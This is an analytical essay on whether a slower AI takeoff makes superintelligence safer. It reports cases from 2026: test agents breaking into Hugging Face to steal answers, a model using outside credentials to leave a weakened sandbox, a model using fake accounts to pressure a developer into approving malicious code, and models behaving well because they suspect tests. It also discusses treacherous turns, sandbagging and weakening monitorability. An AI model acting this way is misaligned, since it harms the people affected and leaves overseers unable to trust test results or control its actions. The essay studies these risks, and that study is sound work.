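Even nine rounds might not be enough for human researchers. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls them too scarce and too slow. He puts much of the hope for alignment on AI systems that do alignment research. OpenAI's plan depends on this too. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that the company will need AIs to work alongside its researchers to make sufficient progress.

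In the reconstruction of OpenAI's case, this isn't circular because developers use each generation to align the next, as they might use GPT-5 to align GPT-6, so they don't need an aligned superintelligence to align a superintelligence. Each model only has to be safe enough to use and good enough to help align a successor a little more capable than itself. People check the work at each stage, and the argument assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it.

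This part of the case depends on small steps in capability between generations. If one generation is harmless and the next could overthrow a government, the harmless one has to align something far beyond anything it or its developers understand. So on this reconstruction, continuous progress is preferable to jumps, even if takeoff as a whole is fairly quick.

Smaller steps mean more steps, though, and each can go wrong. Suppose developers think a single large jump to superintelligence carries a 40% risk of losing control. If they instead take ten steps, each with an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If each step carries a 6% risk, the total is about 46%, which is worse than the single jump. In this example, ten steps are safer only if the risk of each is below about 5%. It probably would be if a helper can recognise most faults in a successor that resembles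 it, but it might not be if the helper's own faults are hard to see and it passes them on.

Looking for those faults before the next step also takes time. Carlsmith argues that safety progress takes time, so humanity fails if at any stage it has too little time to make the next stage safe. Automating the research changes how much time is needed, but doesn't bring it to zero.

Using AI to speed up alignment research may not make a takeoff safer, because AI can also speed up research on making AI more capable. Suppose that AI does alignment research ten times as fast as people, so that a problem that would have taken them 20 years takes two. A two-year takeoff is then just long enough to solve it. But if AI also speeds up capabilities research tenfold, that takeoff lasts about ten weeks, and alignment researchers are no better off than before. They gain from automation only if AI helps alignment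 more than capabilities, or if developers use more of it for alignment and hold back the next generation until the work is done.

Carlsmith favors restraint, or at least the ability to exercise it, which the essay calls "building the brakes". Some people accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, yet still oppose any serious slowdown. Carlsmith replies that their plan for those scenarios is to die. This argument doesn't prove that slowing down is wise overall, and Carlsmith discusses several ways it could backfire, such as by concentrating power in whoever enforces the slowdown.

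### Alarm, money and regulation

Laboratories could in principle run their experiments and build their AI assistants unnoticed, but another part of the case depends on people outside the laboratories noticing.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect concern about AI to spread through society during a slow takeoff, because the danger would look imminent. They think public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that the total amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what researchers had done before. This figure is the largest in the case for a slower phase, and it depends heavily on whether so many people can usefully work on alignment at once.

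Suppose 100 researchers work on safety for the ten years before takeoff, and 10,000 work on it during a two-year takeoff, for totals of 1,000 and 20,000 researcher-years. If work during takeoff is also three times as valuable, those two years are worth 60 times as much as the previous ten. But if each tenfold increase in staff only doubles the speed of progress, because some results have to wait for others, the larger group is only four times as fast as the smaller one. Its two years are then worth 2.4 times the previous ten, even with work during takeoff still counted as three times as valuable.

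| Length of takeoff | Value relative to the ten years before, if staff add up fully | Value if ten times the staff only doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 times | 0.6 times |
| 2 years | 60 times | 2.4 times |
| 5 years | 150 times | 6 times |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that work done in sequence has advantages over work done in parallel, but expect the greater quantity of parallel work to outweigh them. They also note that a slower takeoff lets more of the extra work happen in sequence. This could matter a lot. In the right-hand column, even a hundredfold increase in staff during a six-month takeoff achieves less than a few specialists had already managed in a decade.

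Governments also tend to respond to events. According to the reconstruction of OpenAI's case, this is a reason to value the period between the first use of powerful systems and AGI, because legislators can then see what they are regulating and still have time to draft and enforce a law. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

A warning shot in July 2026 gives some idea of how people might respond to future ones. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month, AI laboratories wanted government-backed rules that would bind every company at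 the same time and make it possible to verify a slowdown, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

OpenAI also slowed part of its own work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for its latest models intended for release while staff tightened security and extended monitoring. On August 7, after signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted Astra to more secure systems. The computing power it gave to Astra-class models in this kind of work fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by moving work to other models.

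The alarm was real and the response came within days, but the company's total use of computing power for this work hardly changed. Warning shots make people safer only if someone turns the alarm into restrictions that stay in force, and if the incidents come early enough and do little enough damage for anyone to respond. They also have to make people cautious. A government could respond to the same break-in by deciding that it needs such agents before its enemies have them.

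Carlsmith's simple model of two rival countries gives a reason to think caution could win. Suppose a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country does better to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and victory may be worth far less than that. In that case, each country does best by copying the other. A frightening incident that both witness could move them from racing to restraint, but only if both come to believe in the danger, because a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever the other side does.

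### A world that already has human-level AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants no one to build superintelligence for a long time, has described the danger with little attention to any period of human-level AI. A critic on LessWrong objected that a few years with AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security would make the world much less like today's by the time superintelligence arrived. The critic argued that people would then have more ways to protect themselves from it.

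Human-level AIs could do a lot of research, including research on alignment. People could study them to learn when AI becomes seriously misaligned, and could give them jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence, such as monitoring it. Human-level AIs might be misaligned too, but the critic thought people could probably control them, because their abilities would be much closer to their human guards' abilities. The critic judged an AI takeover to be about a third as likely with a three-year period of this kind, but still put the overall chance at about 35%.

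Pachocki similarly describes a defence in which AI would secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new protective measures. Pachocki also considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models *quickly*. A slower phase helps defenders only if attackers also slow down, or if defenders use the extra time to deploy their existing AI across power grids, hospitals and banks.

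Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slow takeoff would probably leave many parties with powerful AI. The first developer would sell access, and competitors would have time to catch up. They aren't sure this is good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to the present one for a while. It would also make the world less vulnerable to a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. An AI that did this would face systems from other developers that hadn't turned on people.

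All of this assumes that most human-level AIs are on the human side, or at least under human control. If they all come from similar training and share the same hidden fault, having more of them gives no protection. Another participant in the same discussion gave about a 60% chance that AIs won't scheme (secretly work against their developers) in the vast majority of contexts until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. The same person gave only about a 35% chance that this holds and that people also have time to hand alignment work over to such AIs successfully. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much this hope depends on the AIs being trustworthy before anyone can prove it.

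### The benefits of length and of gradual change

Some of these four benefits come from having more time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and others come from weaker AI changing the world beforehand. Supporters usually attribute all four to a single thing, "slow takeoff", but a takeoff can have either of these features without the other.

In the earlier examples, the takeoff was long but sudden when a company secretly spent three years building superintelligence, and gradual but short when output doubled over four years before a one-week leap.

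| Source of safety | Long but sudden | Gradual but short |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on nearly dangerous systems | Three years of them, inside one company | Many on weaker AI, almost none at human level |
| AI that aligns its successors | Possible, if the company takes small steps | No time to check each step |
| Alarm, money and regulation | Little, unless the secret gets out | Four years of it |
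| Human-level AI for defence | Exists, but only the company has it | Weaker AI is everywhere, human-level AI hardly at all |

According to The Decoder, OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough but now expects steady improvement, and it has turned to learning about safety from the systems it already has. This approach makes sense if each system resembles the next, but the size of the steps between systems doesn't determine how long the company will have with each one.

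Faster economic growth before superintelligence helps safety by showing the public and governments what is coming, and by putting AI into the hands of the people who would have to defend against more dangerous AI. It isn't needed for laboratory experiments or for AI that aligns its successors, because a careful company could do both while the economy grew at 3% a year. Growth helps most if the main obstacle to safety is that too few people are paying attention, and least if the obstacle is a technical problem that only time with advanced systems can solve.

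A pause in training could in principle make the phase before superintelligence both longer and more gradual. Irving told Reed that businesses have barely begun to use what existing models can do. If developers stopped training new models, he said, people would still be learning to get more out of the old ones ten years later. The economy would keep changing while the most capable systems stayed the same. Irving accepts that stronger models would bring larger benefits, and would give up some of those benefits to gain time.

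Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a slow takeoff so much better than a fast one that they would accept a worse AI design to get it. Safety researchers have opposed AI modelled on the brain because it would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal structure. But that obscurity might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself quickly, so perhaps researchers should prefer it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still don't advise researchers to prepare mainly for a slow takeoff, because a fast one would leave so little time for safety work that each piece of work done beforehand would matter more.

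### OpenAI's position in 2026

In 2023 Altman thought an early start would make slow takeoff more likely. OpenAI's statements in 2026 focus more on slowing AI down on purpose. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had already said it hoped safety experiments would help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches the ability to improve itself. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate such a slowdown, so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep pace.

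By September OpenAI was building an automated AI researcher, which it aims to finish by March 2028. But it wrote that the reasons for automating research do not make rapid recursive self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It said it doesn't yet know how to get safely to fully self-improving AI and cannot assume that alignment will keep up. On the same day, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He favours steering automated research towards safety and slowing development where confidence is lacking, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

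OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). In this version of slow takeoff, developers have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they move to the next level of capability. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that rises with confidence does depend entirely on who judges that confidence, and companies that profit from raising the limit have a reason to be easily satisfied.

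Anthropic has reached a similar position. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow AI improvement so that work on preventing its risks can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so the odds are not fixed. According to Landymore, Anthropic is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

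Some supporters of a slower takeoff think far more time than this is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't think people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. If that's right, a takeoff that lasts three years instead of one would give researchers much more time but still leave a large risk.

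## The case that a slower phase buys little safety or costs some

Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that the speed of takeoff matters much. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *What if AI is developed only slowly* argues that slow development, with years for AI to become part of society, "would very likely be catastrophic" too.

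### The endpoint argument

Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict where AI development ends but not how it gets there. AI might become dangerous within six months, if fairly dumb models turn out to be able to do AI research by thinking for a very long time. Or the field might stall for six years until someone has a critical insight, which then takes another six years to mature. Either way, they expect AI to keep improving faster than people can improve themselves, and more and more power to go to AIs. Once some group of AIs can take the planet's resources, they argue, there is no way back, and the future goes well only if part of that group cares deeply about happy, healthy, free people.

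If this argument is right, there is a deadline that a slow phase doesn't remove. Supporters of a slow phase don't claim otherwise, but they hope that people will have learned how to build AIs that care by then. To reject this hope, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that a few extra years with increasingly capable AI would teach people little of what they need to know. If that's true, the argument counts against any slow phase that ends in superintelligence, however well governments manage it.

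They do think time can help, since MIRI wants a halt that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build. They disagree with supporters of a slow phase about how much people can learn while AI is still improving. Clara Collier, a reviewer quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, likewise thinks the two sides differ less in how seriously they take the problem than in how they expect AI to progress.

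### Whether AI would hide its aims

One reason a slower phase may teach people little is that an AI might behave well until it can seize power, which is known as a treacherous turn. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the strategy to "lay low and act nice" until then is so obvious that even people of modest intelligence can usually manage it. Giving a politician power in a board game, while they know someone is watching, wouldn't show whether they would abuse high office. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the danger to a coup, which is also hard to see coming.

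Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI that wants to destroy humanity and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do it. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, so its best plan is to pretend to be less capable than it is for a year. If its IQ doubled every five years instead, it would have to pretend for ten years. People would have ten times as long before it could build the weapon, but they would get no more warning if it kept up the pretense throughout.

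But the AI would have to avoid giving itself away for ten years. Suppose testers have a 5% chance each month of exposing it while its IQ is between 200 and 400, and a 2.5% chance between 400 and 800.

| Monthly chance of exposure at first | Total chance if IQ doubles every six months | Total chance if IQ doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

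In this example, more time is useless only if the testers have no chance of success. The figures hold only if each month's tests are independent. If every test has the same blind spot, an AI that passes in the first month because of it will also pass in the hundredth.

The chance probably wouldn't be zero at the start, because deception has to work from the first generation of AI that attempts it, and that generation may not be very good at it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, made a related point in a debate with Yudkowsky. He sees no strong reason why the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people should be close to the level at which they could win. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot but can't overpower humanity.

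If AIs start plotting long before they can win, developers can catch the clumsy ones and learn which remedies work. If they start only long after they could have won, people will for a while have AIs that are more capable than themselves and aren't plotting, and can ask them for help with alignment. The worst case is that the capability level at which AIs start plotting is about the same as the level at which they can win. A slower takeoff puts more time between the two levels unless they are exactly the same.

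MIRI expects people to waste this opportunity. Because the first deceptive AIs are clumsy, some observers will conclude that AI deception isn't dangerous. A regulator could prevent this mistake by requiring companies to investigate every case of deception. Developers may also train a model until they no longer see dangerous thoughts, even though it still has them where nobody can see. Even the best-governed slow phase would have this problem, because it comes from the training methods.

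### Whether the lessons carry over

Even if no AI hid anything, Yudkowsky thinks experience with weak AI would be a poor guide to strong AI. In the debate with Shlegeris, he imagined a city raising a dragon. However much its people learn from the baby, they don't know whether their methods will work on an adult that can burn the city down. They face the same problem whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help.

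Yudkowsky (2026) supports this with cases from engineering and war in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). NASA had experience of earlier probes when it built the Mars Observer for $813 million, but it lost contact with the spacecraft three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The likely cause was a build-up of fuel and oxidizer vapours that had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space. No test on Earth had fully reproduced those conditions.

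Engineers designed an earlier probe, Viking 1, so they could repair its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. The German army's invasion of France in 1940 was also continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their fortifications between crossings.

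Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that people will get only one chance with the first AI that could defeat them. Christiano agrees but rejects the claim that failures before that point teach nothing about alignment. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never claimed this, and that the question is whether people can learn *enough*. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks this depends on how long people have with weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. A slow phase directly gives people more time with weaker AIs. Stories about space probes can't show how much of what people learn from those AIs will carry over to stronger ones.

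In the earlier debate, Yudkowsky supposed that 24 things change between AI that people can safely experiment on and AI that could kill them. In his example, people see early signs of 12 changes and foresee another 6, but miss the last 6. He argued that if only two-thirds of their solutions still work after the changes they missed, everyone dies. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist makes a similar estimate, and an optimist points out that engineers on land often build machines that work in aircraft and submarines.

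The estimate depends on how the solutions fit together. If people need 18 separate solutions and each has an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance that all of them work is less than one in a thousand. But if the solutions are alarms, any one of which would let people shut the AI down in time, five with the same independent two-thirds chance give a 99.6% chance that at least one works. Real safeguards would be somewhere between these two cases. They would also tend to fail together if the AI was looking for a way past all of them, so the estimate also depends heavily on whether AIs are working against people.

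A slow phase could also help by reducing the number of changes that arrive at once. Another participant in the debate expected that if progress is gradual, most changes would come one at a time, so that people could deal with each before the next. Yudkowsky doubted that the changes would be spaced out like this, and doubted even more that companies would stop to make repairs. He allowed that if a couple of years of careful testing were enough, the world might be able to secure those years with less sacrifice than a complete shutdown would require. His objection to the companies' conduct therefore applies only to an ungoverned slow phase, though any slow phase would still face his objection to generalising from weak AI to strong AI.

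### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives a different reason why these years might teach people little. In 2025, he predicted that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would never become superintelligent. He expected someone to discover another kind of learning algorithm instead, which would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

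Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. The human genome is small, so the learning algorithm it encodes can't be extremely complicated. Yet the brain that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, science and rockets without any change to its design. He expects that until researchers find this core, the systems they build in search of it will do nothing that language models can't do better, and so will attract little attention. After that, getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence might take 30 person-years or less, whereas *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

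Language models could drive a moderate growth phase for years without changing any of this. Safety researchers would spend those years studying the wrong kind of AI. Regulators would learn to watch large data centres, but Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics chip may be enough to train the new kind, so tens of thousands of groups could build it. Widespread weaker AI wouldn't be much protection either, because a superintelligence could exploit weaknesses in computer systems and people that the weaker systems had left untouched.

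One critic replied that the new kind of AI would have weak versions too. Developers would probably combine them with language models, and would run them in huge data centres while they were still inefficient. The critic expected someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Another critic argued that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Byrnes answered that a system missing some of those parts might still do nothing that language models can't.

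Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids in the same class as search engines, but that part of the forecast now looks wrong, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Language models might therefore help discover the new algorithm and help people study it. This makes the new kind of AI less likely to surprise everyone, but it doesn't show that intelligence has no simple core.

If Byrnes is right, we can't rely on any slow phase based on language models for safety, even with good regulation, because nobody can regulate an algorithm they haven't heard of. He would nonetheless like superintelligence to arrive later, and he wants researchers to start preparing for brain-like AI while it is still obscure.

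### More developers and more competition

Other critics accept that extra time is useful but worry about what else will happen during it. Alexander observes that in a sudden takeoff, whoever builds the first superintelligence has complete control over the process. That would be disastrous if the developer were careless, but a careful one could do everything right without having to persuade anyone else. In a gradual takeoff, the outcome depends on the usual competition between companies and governments, and nobody controls it.

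Arnold, whom Alexander quotes, finds a slower takeoff potentially more frightening than a sudden one because nobody can plan far ahead when each new system may change what is possible. Fairly stupid AI could also run out of control and kill everyone before self-improving AI exists. If people solve that problem, they still have to face self-improving AI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted the larger number of developers as a protection, because other AIs could resist one that turned on people. Having more developers protects people only if the careful ones can stop the damage the most reckless one causes. If attack is much easier than defence, every new developer adds to the danger.

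Competition also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose building AI safely takes 10% longer than building it carelessly, a delay known as a *safety tax*. After three months of takeoff, a careful company would be only about eight days behind a careless rival. After three years it would be more than three months behind, and customers and investors would have had plenty of time to switch to the rival. An ungoverned slow phase could therefore put more pressure on careful companies the longer it lasts.

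But a slow phase gives people time to react to accidents, and a company whose product causes a scandal may lose more customers than one whose product is three months behind. Rules that bind every developer, like those the laboratories wanted after the break-in at Hugging Face, would impose the same safety tax on all of them. If governments can enforce such rules on foreign rivals too, this argument is a reason to govern a slow phase rather than avoid one.

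### Small steps and public unrest

A gradual takeoff may have no definite moment before which developers must be sure that going further is safe. Scientists had such a moment before the first nuclear explosion, when physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and again when others examined whether experiments at the CERN particle collider could cause a catastrophe. In a gradual takeoff, developers can take each small step without much thought, and each step that does no harm makes people less worried about the next.

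Suppose a company does a full safety review only when a new model is more than 20% more capable than the previous one. Five improvements of 15% would then double its models' capability without a review. The company could fix this by comparing each model with the last one it *reviewed*. The second improvement would then trigger a review, because the total gain would be 32%. Small steps also make it easier to find the cause of a fault, so they are dangerous mainly when nobody tracks the total gain.

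Growing dependence on AI is harder to fix. By the time people see a reason to stop, hospitals and power grids may need AI to function, and societies have seldom given up a technology that brought them large benefits. A government could require essential services to stay able to run without AI, but the services would have to pay for staff and equipment they rarely used.

AI could also put millions of people out of work well before it becomes superintelligent. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and a government struggling to keep order may have little attention left for AI safety. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, just as a sound bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by expecting superintelligence a "social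 singularity", whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Governments could reduce the risk of unrest by sharing the gains from AI, for example through a basic income. Unrest might also make AI safer if it led to restrictions on reckless developers. But an angry public might care much more about jobs than about alignment, and the resulting laws could protect certain professions without restricting the most dangerous research.

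### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which capability never jumps and AIs never conspire. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. An economy needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have an incentive to keep people healthy and reasonably content. That incentive disappears if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

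Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. The economy produces what people want largely because people spend what they earn by working. A company that insists on human workers and human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Students will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens.

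Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become harder over time for people to use one system to correct another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and that the resulting policies make those companies richer still.

At first people might not feel any poorer. Suppose output grows by 20% a year for ten years, from 100 to 619, while the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages still rise slightly, from 60 to 62, even though workers' share of the economy has shrunk. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* if people can no longer afford what they need. In this example, if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy sixfold, workers' wages would buy only about a sixth as much of them as before.

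A takeoff of a few weeks would leave no time for this process, but it wouldn't preserve people's influence either. A superintelligence could still do all their jobs, and they would have almost no time to negotiate their place in the new economy. A slow phase would give them years to negotiate, but they may instead give up their influence through many small concessions, none of which seems worth a fight.

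Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive, and thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that could slow or reverse the process, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public opinion. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

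Workers and voters have often forced governments to change course, which gives this objection some force. But most of those workers could hurt their employers by striking, and a strike is much less of a threat to a company that no longer needs its staff. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early part of a slow phase. It also doesn't show that resistance would end well, since a society might escape gradual disempowerment but fall into the kind of conflict that Jedlička predicts.

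Regulation is also a weaker remedy for this danger than for competition or careless small steps, because the governments that would regulate may themselves stop needing people. A country that protects human jobs could fall behind one that doesn't. Laws that secure people's income and political power would have to come early in a slow phase, while employers still need workers and governments still need the taxes those workers pay.

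## What the gradual years so far have produced

The years since 2022 provide some evidence about whether people learn from weaker AI and act on warning signs. Companies have released a series of models, most somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers, regulators and the public have had time to react. If supporters of a slower phase are right, this period should have produced better methods for making AI safe, and institutions that respond to small accidents before large ones happen.

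### Better conduct in tests

The clearest success is in safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacks new models to test their safety rules. Its testers look for, among other things, a *universal jailbreak*, a general way round those rules. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time the testers needed to find one had risen about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past some safeguards in every system they tried.

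Developers can learn quickly from jailbreaks because testers know at once when one works. It's harder to learn how an AI will behave when nobody is trying to misuse it, but here too the scores have improved. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other computers. It weakens the sandbox on purpose and counts how often a model uses credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. Its successor Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced five months later in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's report on the release. Because the sandbox is weak, these figures measure how readily a model exploits a weakness, not how often it escapes in ordinary use.

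Progress between those two models was uneven. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. More capable models also don't always behave better. Mythos 5 was more capable than the models before it but behaved worse. Results for the smaller Sonnet 5 might suggest that alignment does improve with capability, since Anthropic reported that it did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but worse than more capable recent models.

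AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

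Anthropic blamed this incident, and some others it had found in its own records, partly on poor security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in the safety reports it published with earlier models. Its researchers had therefore learned about these faults from weaker systems, as the case for a slower phase predicts, but had not fixed them before training a stronger one.

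### Why a better score can mean less

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or those models may have behaved better because they detected that they were being tested.

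AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) has since given a reason to take the second explanation seriously. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If *s* is the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, then

*overall misconduct rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)*

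Suppose the model misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios overall, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, its misconduct rate in the rest is 3.1% divided by (1 − *s*).

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible misconduct rate in the others |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row combines a score from Anthropic's tests with a rate of suspicion from AISI's, so it's an illustration and not an estimate. It is also an upper bound, because a model may consider that it's in a test and still behave as it otherwise would have, in which case the rate is 3.1% throughout. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether suspicion changed the model's behavior, and the range of possible rates widens as models become more suspicious.

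Developers could look only at the scenarios in which the model did not suspect a test. If the model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, a thousand scenarios leave 40 to look at. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misconduct in such cases could be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand unsuspected scenarios with no misconduct would lower that limit to 0.3%. Some of the 40 may also not belong there, because the model may suspect a test without writing its suspicion down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

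This can happen even if an AI isn't hiding any aims. If developers train a model on situations that resemble their tests and reward it for leaving forbidden files alone, it could learn to leave them alone everywhere or only in situations of that kind. Both earn the same reward, so the more closely training follows a test, the less developers can infer from a good score about anything else. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

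One reply is that a model that always suspects a test will behave well even in real work. That could be true for some time, but safety would then depend on the model never learning to tell real work from a test, and models have been getting better at recognising tests.

Monitoring models in real use avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't require anyone to build a convincing test. Companies commonly have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm. In May 2026 AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) and warned that the foundations of such oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. By December AISI had run its own tests on new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties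 that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This record partly supports both sides. Researchers foresaw a problem and within seven months had measurements confirming it, which they couldn't have made if AI had jumped straight from its 2022 level to superintelligence. The gradual path gave them a better idea of the danger, but the problem still got worse, and they didn't find a method that kept up with it.

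### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments since 2025. In that year's pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026 the company had raised a similar rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

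Anthropic's argument for "low" is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that they are very unlikely to be pervasively and severely misaligned without the company knowing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Any one of these might keep people safe for now, but some would hold for longer than others.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on the argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, and they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if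 there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reason for the low risk matters when planning a slower phase, because developers who rely on a model's limited capabilities for safety are also working to remove those limits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the total risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and the other probabilities stay the same, the total risk is 2.5%, which is fifty times as high.

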